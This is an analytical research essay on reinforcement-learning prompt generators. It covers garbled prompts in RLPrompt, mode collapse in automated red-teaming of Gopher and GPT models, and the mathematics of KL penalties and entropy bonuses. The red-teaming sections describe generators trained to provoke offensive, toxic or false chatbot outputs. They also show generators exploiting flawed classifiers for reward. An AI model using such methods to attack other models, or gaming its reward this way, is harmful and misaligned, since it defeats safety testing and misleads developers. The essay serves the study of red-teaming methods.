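A good explanation for these ungrammatical prompts is that they vastly outnumber fluent ones. Suppose a film-review prompt owes its entire score to "Absolutely" in the last place, and the other four tokens make no difference. There are 6.4 × 10¹⁸ ways to fill those four places, and only 160,000 of them satisfy the fluency limit. All of them earn the same reward, so fluent prompts are rare among the top scorers only because there are so few of them. Even a small preference for fluency could be enough to select one without reducing performance on the task.

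Policy gradients can also preserve meaningless tokens, because every token in a prompt gets the same advantage. If "Absolutely" first earns a high reward in a prompt that also contains the fragment "imal", the update makes both more likely. By the time the baseline has risen to match that reward, the pair may be well established, and the reward doesn't favour replacing "imal" with a real word. The effect may be weaker in RLPrompt, which uses soft Q-learning and so learns a prediction for each token.

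Limiting which tokens a prompt can use is an easy way to remove some junk, but it doesn't make the words form a sentence. In *Prompts have evil twins* (2023), researchers removed about 15,000 of the 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary of Llama, Meta's language model, leaving mainly pieces of English words. The resulting prompts had fewer special characters but were not significantly better at reproducing the effect of the original prompts.

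### Where the generator looks

A training run can only find prompts that its generator samples. RLPrompt samples from its generator's most probable tokens, the top 256 in classification and the top 50 in rewriting. Those lists change as training adjusts the generator, so they don't keep the search close to ordinary English.

RLPrompt's generator may not favor fluent prompts even at the start of training. RLPrompt adds a network to a frozen language model. If that network starts with random weights, and nothing carries the language model's original output past it, the first samples will already be scrambled.

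The fluency limit restricts the search to a narrow part of English. It allows only 20 opening words, and all six of the fluent prompts that Deng and colleagues list begin with "I", "This" or "The". An instruction would more naturally begin with "Rewrite" or "Change", which are unlikely to be among those 20. The limit may therefore have excluded instructions at the first word, before the search could score their effect on the target.

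*ADAPT* (Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins, 2025) compared two starting prompts for a gradient search, one written by a language model and the other made of random tokens. The search reached a higher score from the language model's prompt in 62% of cases. This probably exaggerates the benefit of a fluent start, because the researchers had picked these two prompts as the best and worst of six. Chance also mattered, since repeated runs from the same prompt typically ended with scores that differed by 20% of the highest score found in a large collection of ordinary text.

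### Why predictable prompts often do better

Among readable prompts, the more predictable ones usually work better. In *Demystifying Prompts in Language Models via Perplexity Estimation*, Gonen, Iyer and colleagues (2022) wrote a few prompts for each task, had GPT-3 paraphrase them, and translated the results into other languages and back. This gave them roughly 90 to 180 prompts per task. They measured the perplexity of each prompt together with its input, averaged over 1,000 inputs, and compared it with the prompt's performance.

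For OPT-175B, the largest OPT model, the correlation between a prompt's perplexity and its accuracy was −0.77 on news topics. On translating single words, the correlation between perplexity and the probability of the right answer was about −0.45 in every language tested. On IMDB film reviews, one of the exceptions, the model tended to give the right answer a higher probability when the prompt was less predictable, with a correlation of +0.35.

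Gonen and colleagues also tried choosing prompts by perplexity alone. The three most predictable prompts beat the handwritten ones by an average of 1.8 points with OPT-175B and 2.3 points with Bloom, another large open model. But on news topics, this method lowered Bloom's accuracy by 12.5 points.

These results cover much lower perplexities than RLPrompt's. The least predictable prompts in one of Gonen and colleagues' tasks had a perplexity of about 25, and they included clear questions such as "Is this example correct English usage?" RLPrompt's rewriting prompts averaged about 254,000. The two figures come from different models and methods, but that can't account for a gap this large. Gonen and colleagues warn that their finding may not hold for arbitrary token sequences, and Kervadec and colleagues later found that garbled prompts can have both higher perplexity and higher accuracy.

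Readable prompts for the same task mostly contain similar content words, so they differ mainly in phrasing. Phrasing alone can change accuracy substantially. OPT-175B reached 40.9% accuracy with "What is this piece of news regarding?" and 71.2% with "What is the most accurate label for this news article?" A search over all tokens can also change the content words, and the gain from a better keyword may outweigh the loss from unfamiliar phrasing.

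A trend among typical prompts is also weak evidence about the highest-scoring one. Suppose fluent five-token prompts scored one standard deviation higher than garbled ones on average, so that anyone comparing a mixed sample would conclude that fluency helps. But under the earlier assumptions, the best garbled prompt would score 10.1 standard deviations above the garbled average, and the best fluent prompt only 6.1.

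### When higher scores go with clearer prompts

In another experiment, Cardoso and colleagues found that higher-scoring prompts were easier to interpret, even though the reward had no term for fluency. They rewarded each prompt for how strongly it activated one feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google. They took the features from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into separate parts. Many of these parts respond to something recognisable, such as text about magnets.

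Three raters scored from 1 to 5 how clearly each prompt showed the pattern its feature responds to. Across 60 features, the correlation between the strength of the feature and the rating was 0.645. Prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any example from the text collection were nearly always interpretable. Adding a moderate fluency penalty did not noticeably improve the ratings, and stronger penalties made it harder to activate the features.

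A reward for activating a feature favours text with a clear subject, because the most direct way to activate a feature for magnets is to write about magnets. A task score, such as accuracy on news articles, can be raised in many ways, including with suggestive words and meaningless fragments. The raters also looked for a visible pattern, which a prompt can have without being grammatical. When Cardoso and colleagues searched for text that would activate features for both magnets and Marvel films, one result contained "Stark magnet", which combines the two subjects but is not a sentence.

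Part of the correlation may come from failed searches. A search that gets stuck produces a prompt that barely activates the feature and shows no pattern, which lowers both numbers. A better search might therefore replace some garbled prompts with clearer ones.

RLPrompt's two-token prompts, for example, averaged 76.8% accuracy on news articles, about four points below the hand-assembled "Reviewer Stories". Deng and colleagues tried several such combinations, so that prompt's higher score may be partly luck. Even so, with only two tokens to choose, the typical run missed a prompt that was more accurate and easier to understand.

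## Why do red-teaming generators settle on a few prompts?

Red teaming needs many different prompts, but in two early experiments the generators settled on very few. In one, the generator wrote fluent questions that drew bad replies, but most were on a single theme. In the other, the generator wrote strings of two words that drew no bad replies.

### Fluent questions about invisibility

Perez and colleagues tested a chatbot made from Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion weights, by instructing it to be respectful and polite. They also used Gopher as the generator. Before fine-tuning it, they had it continue a list of questions to ask someone, and collected half a million distinct questions. The classifier labeled the chatbot's replies to 3.7% of these questions (18,444) as offensive. They then fine-tuned the generator on most of the questions that drew offensive replies, and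 started reinforcement learning from there.

Training used an actor-critic algorithm called A2C, with batches of 16 questions. It minimised α times the KL penalty plus (1 − α) times the A2C loss, so a lower α gives the reward more influence. The penalty was meant to stop the generator from collapsing onto a single high-reward text.

| Where the questions came from | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Distinct three-word sequences |
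|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher, before training | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% |
| Gopher, fine-tuned on successful questions | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.4 | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.35 | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, α = 0.3 | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% |
| People paid to provoke chatbots | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% |

At α = 0.3, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". A typical question was what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The generator may have repeated itself more than the table shows, because Perez and colleagues removed exact duplicates and kept sampling until they had enough distinct questions.

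These questions are repetitive, but most of the invisibility questions among the published samples are ordinary English, unlike the garbled text that RLPrompt produced. A few contain slips, such as one that offers a choice between being "invisible or invisible". Fewer than one in five of the questions at α = 0.3 were offensive themselves, compared with more than a third of those written by people. The generator had found a real weakness that an ordinary user might run into.

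But a developer who read only these questions would learn little about other faults. Before training, the successful questions also covered embarrassing moments, life lessons and favourite things. The untrained generator succeeded one-eleventh as often, but it found a wider range of faults.

The invisibility theme appeared before reinforcement learning. The untrained generator's successes include a question about becoming invisible, in a group with questions about acting without rules or consequences. Fine-tuning on those successes probably made such questions more common, and reinforcement learning then increased their share much further.

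The shape of the reward may have contributed. The reward is −log(1 − p), where p is the classifier's probability that the reply is offensive. Raising p from 5% to 50% adds 0.64 to the reward, while raising it from 95% to 99% adds 1.61. A small improvement to a question that is already almost certain to work therefore adds more reward than a large improvement to a weak one. This favours refining a pattern that works over developing new ones.

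### Two words and no toxic replies

Casper, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Explore, Establish, Exploit*, used much smaller models. They trained GPT-2-large with PPO to generate prompts, and their first target was GPT-2-xl. The reward combined a group of classifiers' confidence that the target's output was toxic with a diversity term, which was higher when the target's embeddings of the prompts in a batch were further apart. They added the diversity term because earlier prompt generators had tended to collapse onto a few prompts.

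With both parts, an average of 31% of the target's outputs across two training runs were toxic, compared with under 1% when the target wrote without a prompt. There was no comparison with an untrained generator, so some of that increase may come from simply having a prompt on a sensitive subject. The prompts were still disfluent, and many repeated the same few words or phrases. Casper and colleagues could not tell whether the repetition helped produce toxic text or was a by-product of training.

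When they removed the diversity reward and trained again, the prompts consisted almost entirely of the words "would" and "you", in varying order. The target mostly continued with the same words, and none of its outputs were toxic.

This training may not have relied on reward alone. The paper describes no KL penalty, but software for training language models with PPO often includes one. If a penalty was active, it was too weak to keep the prompts close to ordinary English. Otherwise, the experiment doesn't show whether a penalty would have prevented the collapse.

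Casper and colleagues' second target was GPT-3, and they aimed to make it write false statements. They had people label 20,000 of GPT-3's statements as commonly known to be true, commonly known to be false, or neither, and trained classifiers on the labels. The classifiers labelled 30% of GPT-3's ordinary statements as false, compared with 74% of its outputs for the trained generator's prompts. But on a held-out set they recognised only 44% of the statements that people had labelled false, so the 74% is weak evidence of how often the outputs were false.

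Without the diversity reward, 61 of 100 sampled prompts were identical. The repeated prompt was ungrammatical, consisting of a run of first names followed by a fragment of a political headline.

### When the classifier is wrong

A generator can also settle on nonsense because the classifier rewards it. Casper and colleagues repeated the GPT-3 experiment with classifiers trained on CREAK, an existing set of claims labelled true or false. After the generator was trained, these classifiers classified 95% of the outputs as false. But the prompts and outputs were mostly abusive or nonsensical text, or descriptions of violent events, and the outputs were not particularly likely to be untrue.

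The CREAK classifiers were unreliable before the generator started training. They labelled 61% of GPT-3's ordinary statements false, while people labelled only 22% false. Their training data also contained no text that was neither true nor false, so they had to put a string of abuse in one class or the other. The generator learned to produce text that they reliably put in the rewarded class.

Something similar happened when ChatGPT supplied the labels instead of people, even though it could also answer "neither". ChatGPT's labels matched the human labels on only 54% of the statements. The share of outputs that the resulting classifiers classified as false rose from 17% to 76%, and the generators produced either abusive text or strings of programming terms.

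In both cases the training raised the score, as intended, but the reward was flawed. A better optimiser would probably have found even more text that fooled the classifiers.

### A single prompt is always an optimum

Even with a perfect classifier, maximising the average reward doesn't encourage variety. The average reward, J = Σ π(z) R(z), weights each prompt's reward R(z) by its probability π(z). A weighted average can't exceed its largest term, so putting all the probability on the highest-scoring prompt always gives the highest possible J.

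Suppose a generator can write 1,000 questions that each get a reward of 2.9, and one that gets 3.0. Choosing evenly among all 1,001 gives an average of about 2.9, while always writing the best one gives 3.0, more than any other policy. Maximizing the average reward therefore means giving up 1,000 working questions to gain 0.1. Since classifiers return finely graded scores, exact ties between questions should be rare, and the true optimum will usually be a single prompt.

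If several prompts tie for the highest reward, a generator can divide its probability among them in any way without changing J. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, prove this for rewards of zero or one, such as whether the answer to a mathematics problem is correct. A policy that always gives the same correct answer and a policy that gives every correct answer equally often are both optimal. The policy that training reaches therefore depends on the details of the updates.

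This argument explains why optimizing reward alone pushes a generator toward a single question. Perez and colleagues added a KL penalty, which changes the optimum, so the argument doesn't imply that their generator should have ended with only one.

### How a small lead grows

As in the earlier example with four prompts, give each whole prompt i its own score, or logit, zᵢ, which a softmax turns into a probability πᵢ. Raising one logit increases that prompt's probability and takes a share from all the others:

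∂πₖ/∂zᵢ = πₖ(1 − πᵢ) if k = i, and −πₖπᵢ otherwise.

Multiplying by the rewards and adding up gives the exact gradient of the average reward:

∂J/∂zᵢ = πᵢRᵢ − πᵢ Σ πₖRₖ = πᵢ(Rᵢ − J).

The term in brackets is the prompt's advantage. The factor πᵢ appears because the generator learns from a prompt only when it writes that prompt, and it writes common prompts more often. Two prompts with the same reward have the same advantage, but the more common one gets the larger update.

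If a generator chooses among three prompts with rewards 1, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities 0.2, 0.1 and 0.7, the average reward is 0.3. The expected gradient for each logit is the prompt's probability times its reward minus the average, which gives 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14, 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.07 and 0.7 × (−0.3) = −0.21. The first prompt starts out twice as likely as the second, and its logit also rises twice as fast, despite earning the same reward.

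If the steps are small, we can work out the rest of the path exactly. Let w = eᶻ be the weight of each prompt, so its probability is w divided by the total weight. We can set the starting weights to 2, 1 and 7. The three pushes always add up to zero, so the product of the weights stays at 14. For the two good prompts, 1/w falls at the same rate, so 1/w₂ − 1/w₁ stays at 1/2. When the first weight reaches 10, the second is 1/(1/2 + 1/10) = 1.67 and the third is 14/16.7 = 0.84. Dividing by the total gives probabilities of 80%, 13% and 7%.

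| Average reward J | First good prompt | Second good prompt | Worthless prompt | Ratio of the good prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 20% | 10% | 70% | 2:1 |
| 0.67 | 50% | 17% | 33% | 3:1 |
| 0.83 | 66% | 17% | 17% | 4:1 |
| 0.93 | 80% | 13% | 7% | 6:1 |
| 0.99 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 14:1 |

The second good prompt gains probability at first, while the worthless prompt still has plenty to lose. Later the second prompt's probability shrinks, although its reward is still perfect. Its weight stays below 2, because 1/w₂ is always more than 1/2, while the first prompt's weight grows without limit. The ratio of the first weight to the second therefore has no upper bound, and the second prompt's probability tends to zero.

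Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the same gradient, conclude that collapse is inevitable, and describe the ratio between two outcomes as growing exponentially. With equal rewards of one, as in this example, the ratio grows much more slowly because the advantage 1 − J shrinks as training succeeds. At a step size of 0.1, it takes about 140 steps to go from 2:1 to 6:1, another 320 to reach 12:1, and another 1,240 to reach 24:1, so a run that stops early can keep some variety.

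Dividing each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards, as GRPO does, moves the probabilities along the same path faster. When J is 0.93, the standard deviation is about 0.25, so each update is about four times as large.

Sinha and colleagues also say that collapse doesn't depend on the optimisation algorithm or on entropy regularisation, but their proof covers only small steps along the ordinary gradient of the average reward, with one logit per outcome. Adding an entropy bonus changes the objective. With a bonus weight of 0.1, the optimum in the three-prompt case gives each good prompt almost exactly half the probability.

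They do show that an entropy bonus may fail in practice. In one of their experiments, an agent trained with GRPO and an entropy bonus moved on a two-dimensional grid with four equally rewarding regions, and it ended up going mostly to one of them. A stronger bonus might have prevented this collapse.

### Chance, and the advantage of starting ahead

If two good prompts start out equal, the exact gradient keeps them equal. But training estimates the gradient from samples, which are usually uneven. Eight draws from two equally likely prompts split four and four only 27% of the time. The prompt sampled more often gets a larger update, which makes it more likely to be sampled in the next batch, so it tends to extend its lead.

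Lochab and colleagues observed this in a small simulation with three correct outputs and no KL penalty. An output that started ahead ended with most of the probability, and when all three started level, one still took over, with chance determining which. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) proves that, without a KL penalty, a sampled policy choosing among several good options eventually puts all its probability on one. The proof covers a broad class of update rules that tend to reinforce whatever is already common.

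Outputs therefore have a large advantage if the language model already writes them often. *Differential Smoothing Mitigates Sharpening and Improves LLM Reasoning* (2025) reaches the same conclusion for correct solutions to reasoning problems. Correct solutions that are more probable before training are more likely to gain probability, and they gain more of it. The invisibility questions fit this pattern, since they already worked before reinforcement learning began.

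A higher starting probability can even outweigh a somewhat lower reward. Suppose the rewards in the three-prompt example are 0.9, 1 and 0. The average reward J is now 0.28, and the gradients for the first two logits are 0.2 × 0.62 = 0.124 and 0.1 × 0.72 = 0.072, so the first prompt's lead grows even though its reward is lower. The exact gradient would eventually reverse this, because the first prompt's advantage disappears as J approaches 0.9 while the second's does not. But by then the better prompt may be so rare that the generator almost never writes it. With batches of 16, a prompt with a probability of 0.1% appears in only 1.6% of batches.

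A single lucky sample can still make such a rare output more likely again, but the lower the output's probability, the longer that sample takes to occur on average. Lochab and colleagues therefore overstate the loss slightly when they call it irreversible.

### Updates that preserve the ratio

The growing lead comes from the ordinary gradient, and a different update rule can remove it. The natural policy gradient measures the size of a step by how much it changes the probabilities, rather than by how far it moves the logits. *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods* (2019) shows that, for a softmax with one logit per action, this turns into a simple multiplication. *Nearly Minimax-Optimal Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient* (2026) writes the rule out. Applied to whole prompts, it is

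new πᵢ = old πᵢ × exp(ηRᵢ) / normaliser,

where η is the step size and the normaliser makes the probabilities add up to one.

Each update multiplies the probabilities of equally rewarded prompts by the same number, so their ratio never changes. If two good prompts start at 0.2 and 0.1 and a worthless one at 0.7, the worthless prompt's probability falls towards zero and the good ones end at 67% and 33%. *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows more generally that, with exact updates and very small steps, the natural gradient ends at an optimal policy that has, in a generalised sense, the most entropy. Sinha and colleagues attribute collapse among equally good prompts to the average reward alone, but it also depends on how the algorithm updates the policy.

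This protection applies only to prompts with equal rewards. If one prompt has a reward of 3.0 and another 2.9, each update multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(0.1η), and the better prompt eventually gets nearly all the probability.

The protection also fails when prompts are sampled. The rule above needs the reward of every prompt, but training provides rewards only for the prompts that have been drawn. A standard estimate divides the reward of the drawn prompt by its probability and counts all the others as zero. This is right on average but very noisy. In the three-prompt example with η = 0.1, drawing the second good prompt once raises its probability from 10% to 23% and lowers that of the first from 20% to 17%, so the second becomes more likely than the first.

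*Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (2021) measures how strongly different algorithms commit to an action that they happen to sample repeatedly. This "committal rate" is infinite for the sampled natural gradient. Each repetition makes the action more likely, and the probability of the alternatives can shrink so fast that the algorithm never tries them again. An update rule that preserves variety perfectly when all the rewards are known can therefore be especially prone to settling on whichever action it happened to sample often early in training.

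Not all theoretical results point towards collapse. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) argues that one actor-critic method tends to favour policies that spread probability over many actions. The result is for a simple setting with finitely many states and a policy that is linear in its inputs. A2C and PPO belong to the same broad family of methods, but the result doesn't carry over directly to a language model with billions of weights, and in the experiments the prompt generators did settle on a few prompts.

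### Why a theme can take over

The derivation gives every prompt its own logit, but in a language model all prompts share the same weights. An update that makes one prompt more likely therefore also makes similar prompts more likely, so a whole family of prompts can build up a lead at once.

Suppose a generator writes ten different questions about invisibility, each with a probability of 1%, and one unrelated question with a probability of 5%. All eleven earn the same reward. If each question had its own logit, training would raise the unrelated question's logit the most, and its lead in probability would grow. If the weights mainly control the choice of theme, training favors invisibility instead, because its ten questions have a combined probability of 10%. Lochab and colleagues group outputs similarly when they apply their analysis, treating all solutions that use the same line of reasoning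 as one output.

This likely explains why, at α = 0.3, 78% of the questions shared the word "invisible" but still differed in their wording. The word comes early in many of them, and a model that has written "If you were invisible" can finish the sentence in many ways. The KL penalty probably also helped keep the wording varied and fluent. Perez and colleagues did not test how much each factor contributed.

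Shared weights can also help a generator, because what it learns from one successful question may carry over to useful variations it has never written. The generator can then exploit a theme more quickly once it has found one, although the same process narrows its range of themes.

### When collapse is a training failure

None of this explains the strings of "would" and "you". The derivation describes a generator that concentrates on high-reward prompts, and those strings drew no toxic text.

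The generator trained without the diversity reward had toxicity as its only goal, yet it reached 0% toxic outputs, while the generators trained with the reward reached 31%. If training for toxicity alone had found the most effective prompts, adding a second goal could not have produced more toxic outputs. The training therefore failed to find much better prompts that were available.

This conclusion could be wrong, because Casper and colleagues trained the generator against their own classifiers but used a separate classifier to judge the results. The training classifiers might have given the strings high scores, as the CREAK classifiers did with nonsense, even though the separate classifier did not. This is less likely because the training classifiers agreed with the separate one on more than 99% of non-toxic sentences in a validation set, but "would you would you" is not much like a sentence.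 A failure of training is still the better explanation, though the paper doesn't report the rewards these strings earned, which would settle the question.

A generator can get stuck with a low reward when it rarely writes good prompts. Suppose it writes a worthless prompt (reward 0) 99.9% of the time and a perfect one (reward 1) 0.1% of the time. The average reward is 0.001, and the gradient for the perfect prompt's logit is only 0.001 × 0.999. At a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent with the exact gradient takes about 5,000 steps to raise the perfect prompt's probability to 50%. It would take about 70 steps if that probability started at 10%, and about 5 million if it started at one in a million.

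Sampling makes the wait for a better prompt less predictable. Most batches contain only the worthless prompt, so with a batch-average baseline they give no update. Because these batches provide no information about better prompts, the generator's output stops changing and it appears to have converged.

Why the generator began writing those two words is less clear, and Casper and colleagues do not diagnose it. Noise may have started it. Under 1% of the target's unprompted outputs were toxic, so most early prompts probably earned similar, low rewards. The differences between them would then reflect small quirks of the classifiers and chance variation in the target's outputs. PPO implementations often rescale advantages within a batch, much as GRPO does, which would amplify these differences. A few prompts that happened to score higher could become common and crowd out the others, leaving the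 generator with nothing else to learn from.

If so, the diversity reward also helped the generator find prompts that drew toxic text, because it rewarded trying different prompts before the generator had learned which ones worked. A generator that succeeded more often at the start might have needed this reward less. Perez and colleagues began with a fine-tuned model that already succeeded 8.7% of the time, so about three in four batches of 16 questions would have contained at least one success.

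The GPT-3 experiment is harder to classify because Casper and colleagues don't report how often the repeated prompt led to a false statement. The generator had clearly collapsed, since it wrote that prompt 61 times out of 100. If the prompt worked better than the varied ones, repeating it raised the average reward, and only a change to the objective would make the generator write anything else. If it worked worse, the generator was stuck on a poor prompt, and a better starting point or more exploration might have prevented the collapse.

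## What do KL penalties and fluency limits repair, and at what cost?

A KL penalty is the usual way to keep a prompt generator close to ordinary language. The penalty can outweigh the reward from garbled prompts, but it does much less to stop the generator from repeating one good prompt. Both effects follow from the formula for the policy that maximises the penalised reward.

### The best policy under a KL penalty

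With a penalty of weight β, training maximises

J = E[R(z)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π_ref is the reference model, usually the language model that the generator started from. The divergence is an average over the prompts that the generator writes, so the training software can apply the penalty one prompt at a time. It subtracts β[log π(z) − log π_ref(z)] from each prompt's reward, then runs an ordinary policy gradient on the result. This adjusted reward depends directly on the wording, which R(z) does not. It also falls as the generator comes to write the same prompt more often.

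To find the best policy, define

π*(z) = π_ref(z) exp(R(z)/β) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms gives R(z) = β log π*(z) − β log π_ref(z) + β log Z. Putting this into J cancels the reference model and leaves

J = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*).

Z doesn't depend on the generator, and a KL divergence is zero when two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. At π*, every prompt has the same adjusted reward, β log Z.

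*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as a prior and exp(R(z)/β) as evidence that updates it. The update is slight when β is large, but a modest difference in reward can overwhelm the prior when β is small. The mathematics predates its use on language models, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) traces it to research that treats control as an inference problem.

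### What a garbled prompt costs

Comparing two prompts a and b removes Z from the formula:

π*(a)/π*(b) = [π_ref(a)/π_ref(b)] × exp((R(a) − R(b))/β).

RLPrompt had no KL penalty, but the perplexities of its prompts give a rough idea of the effect one would have had. A garbled five-token prompt with a perplexity of 254,000 has a negative log-probability of 5 × ln 254,000, or about 62 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). For a five-token prompt with a perplexity of 82.1, the figure for the prompts that had to be fluent, it is about 22 nats. The difference is 40 nats, so under a KL penalty with weight β, the optimal policy gives the garbled prompt a higher probability only if its reward is higher by more than 40β, which is 0.40 at β = 0.01.

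Deng and colleagues rewarded prompts for content and sentiment. If each score runs from 0 to 1, the test results add up to 1.663 for the garbled prompts and 1.486 for the fluent ones, a difference of 0.177. A KL penalty with β = 0.01 would favour the fluent prompt, because it would subtract 0.40 more from the garbled prompt's reward. The garbled prompt would have the higher reward only if β were below about 0.0044.

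This calculation is only illustrative, because it treats an average perplexity as if it were a single prompt's. A prompt one standard deviation below the average would have a penalty of only about 48 nats. The calculation also compares only two prompts. If all 3.2 × 10²³ five-token strings worked equally well and each had a penalty of 62 nats, together they would outweigh a single fluent prompt by about a million to one. In practice, random strings hardly helped, so most of them would earn a lower reward.

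When prompts earn the same reward, a KL penalty improves the wording without lowering the task score. The factor exp(R(z)/β) is the same for all of them, so the optimal generator produces them in the same proportions as the reference model. Suppose again that a film-review prompt's score depends only on having "Absolutely" as its last token. The other four tokens will be whatever the reference model tends to produce before that word, and fragments such as "imal" will be rare. This holds for any positive β, although if β is very small, noise in training may hide the effect.

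A KL penalty also allows useful words that the top-20 limit excludes. If the reference model opens a text with "Rewrite" once in 10,000 times, the word adds 9.2 nats to the penalty, which lowers the reward by 0.092 at β = 0.01. The generator can still favor the word if it helps enough to make up for that. But the penalty adds up over the length of the prompt, so 14 fluent tokens at a perplexity of 82.1 are penalized as much as the five garbled ones. A penalty on the whole prompt can therefore discourage a clear but long instruction.

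### Why fluent prompts can still repeat

If the reference model is equally likely to write two ordinary questions whose rewards differ by 0.05, then at β = 0.005 the optimal generator writes the higher-reward one exp(10), or about 22,000, times as often as the other.

The next example combines garbled and repeated prompts. It uses the earlier 1,001 questions, one with a reward of 3.0 and the rest with 2.9, and assumes they are all equally likely under the reference model. It adds a garbled question that earns 3.2 but is 40 nats less likely than each of the others. The table gives the optimal probabilities.

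| β | The 1,000 ordinary questions with reward 2.9 | The ordinary question with reward 3.0 | The garbled question | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 99% | 1% | 0% | 2.90 |
| 0.02 | 87% | 13% | 0% | 2.91 |
| 0.01 | 4% | 96% | 0% | 3.00 |
| 0.005 | 0% | 50% | 50% | 3.10 |
| 0.004 | 0% | 0% | 100% | 3.20 |

With β between about 0.005 and 0.014, the generator mostly writes the same fluent question. The gap between garbled text and English is forty nats in this example, with no gap among ordinary questions, so a penalty strong enough to keep the prompts readable can still be too weak to keep them varied. Perez and colleagues saw something similar at their weakest penalty, when most of the questions were readable and most were about invisibility.

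In *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue that the penalised objective itself often has a collapsed optimum. They name a low penalty weight β and equal rewards for all correct outputs as two common settings where this happens.

The table supports the argument about a low β, but when rewards are equal, the formula supports it only partly. In the earlier example of two equally good prompts that started at 20% and 10%, the ordinary gradient let their ratio grow without limit. A KL penalty towards the starting policy stops this growth but preserves the original imbalance, so the ratio at the optimum is 2:1 whatever the value of β. If the reference model writes one successful theme a thousand times as often as another, so will the optimal generator. The title is therefore too strong as a general statement, but it fits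 a generator whose reference model already gives one successful theme a much higher probability than the others.

*SAGE* (2026) makes the same point about reasoning problems, where correct solutions that the reference model rarely generates stay rare even though they earn the full reward. This is a serious limitation for red teaming, because the unusual questions may be the ones developers haven't thought of.

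*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that the optimum gives every action a nonzero probability, provided the reference model does, and concludes that the generator cannot collapse. The proof is correct, but that probability can be very small. At β = 0.01 in the table, each of the 1,000 ordinary questions has a probability of 0.004%, so a particular one would appear about once in 1,400 batches of 16.

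*Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) states that GRPO with a KL penalty still collapses onto a single mode within the high-reward region. When rewards are equal and the reference model is balanced, a training run can easily collapse this way even though the optimum does not. Suppose two equally good prompts each have a probability of 50% under the reference model, and sampling noise has pushed them to 99% and 1%. At β = 0.005, the rarer prompt's reward after the KL penalty is only 0.023 higher. Noise in the classifier can hide a difference that small, and the generator writes the rarer prompt too seldom to learn much from it.

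GX-Chen and colleagues propose MARA, a change to the objective that aims to cover all high-reward modes uniformly. They report that it improved diversity and performance in language models and in models that generate molecules. For prompts, making all good outputs equally likely means cancelling π_ref(z), the factor that makes garbled prompts rare. If garbled prompts counted as good outputs, they would probably receive most of the probability because there are so many of them. A generator trained this way would therefore need a separate fluency test to decide which prompts count as good.

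### Reversing the divergence

The usual penalty is the reverse KL divergence, which averages over the generator's outputs, while the forward version, KL(π_ref ‖ π), averages over the reference model's. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that researchers have concentrated on the reverse version and neglected alternatives that could preserve diversity.

*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the optimum for the forward penalty:

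π(z) = β π_ref(z) / (λ − R(z)),

where λ is a constant slightly above the highest reward. If the best output beats every other by at least Δ, all the others together get at most β/Δ of the probability. In the example without the garbled question, Δ is 0.1. At β = 0.005 the 1,000 other questions keep about 5% between them, compared with 0.0002% under the reverse penalty. That is still a collapse, but a much milder one. With equal rewards, the forward penalty also keeps the reference model's proportions, which agrees with GX-Chen and colleagues' claim that neither direction solves the problem.

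The forward penalty suppresses nonsense far less than the reverse penalty does. If the garbled question is included again, it gets 83% of the probability at β = 0.05 under the forward penalty, and practically none under the reverse penalty. The forward penalty is large when the generator neglects text that the reference model finds likely, but it barely increases when the generator writes a string that the reference model would never produce. Removing the garbled question would take a β of about 0.3. The papers that recommend other divergences mostly study reasoning, where this matters less because a wrong or meaningless answer earns no reward, whereas a meaningless prompt may earn the highest reward.

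### An entropy bonus favours random tokens

The reverse KL penalty combines two different incentives, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* sets out:

−KL(π ‖ π_ref) = H(π) + E[log π_ref(z)],

where H is the entropy. An entropy bonus keeps only the first term and drops the preference for text that the reference model finds likely. Its optimum is proportional to exp(R(z)/β), the same formula as before but with a reference model that picks every token at random.

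In the earlier example, where the prompt needs only "Absolutely" in the last place, an entropy bonus makes every way of filling the other four places equally likely. The chance of getting one that satisfies the top-20 limit is therefore about one in 40 trillion. The bonus prevents collapse, but in this case by spreading the probability over nonsensical prompts.

RLPrompt's soft Q-learning includes an entropy bonus, which may have contributed to the odd wording of its prompts. Choosing the most probable tokens after training removes the randomness of sampling, but it doesn't undo what the generator learned from prompts full of random tokens.

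*Hard Prompts Made Interpretable* (Choi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this by replacing the usual entropy in RLPrompt with sparse Tsallis entropy. Its standard form is ½(1 − Σ p²), where p is the probability of each token. Like the usual entropy, it rewards spreading probability over several tokens, but the optimal policy assigns exactly zero probability to any token whose predicted value falls too far below the best.

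For example, suppose two useful tokens have predicted values of 2.0 and 1.5, and 50,000 useless ones each have a value of 0.1. With the ordinary entropy bonus at weight 1, each useless token is unlikely, but together they get 99.98% of the probability. With the sparse version at the same weight, the two useful tokens get 75% and 25%, and the useless ones get 0%.

Choi and colleagues report a notable improvement over the baselines and more natural prompts than RLPrompt's. Sparse entropy could remove meaningless filler through this mechanism, but there is less reason to expect it to make prompts grammatical. It selects tokens by their predicted value, not by whether they fit the sentence, so a fragment that actually raises the score would survive.

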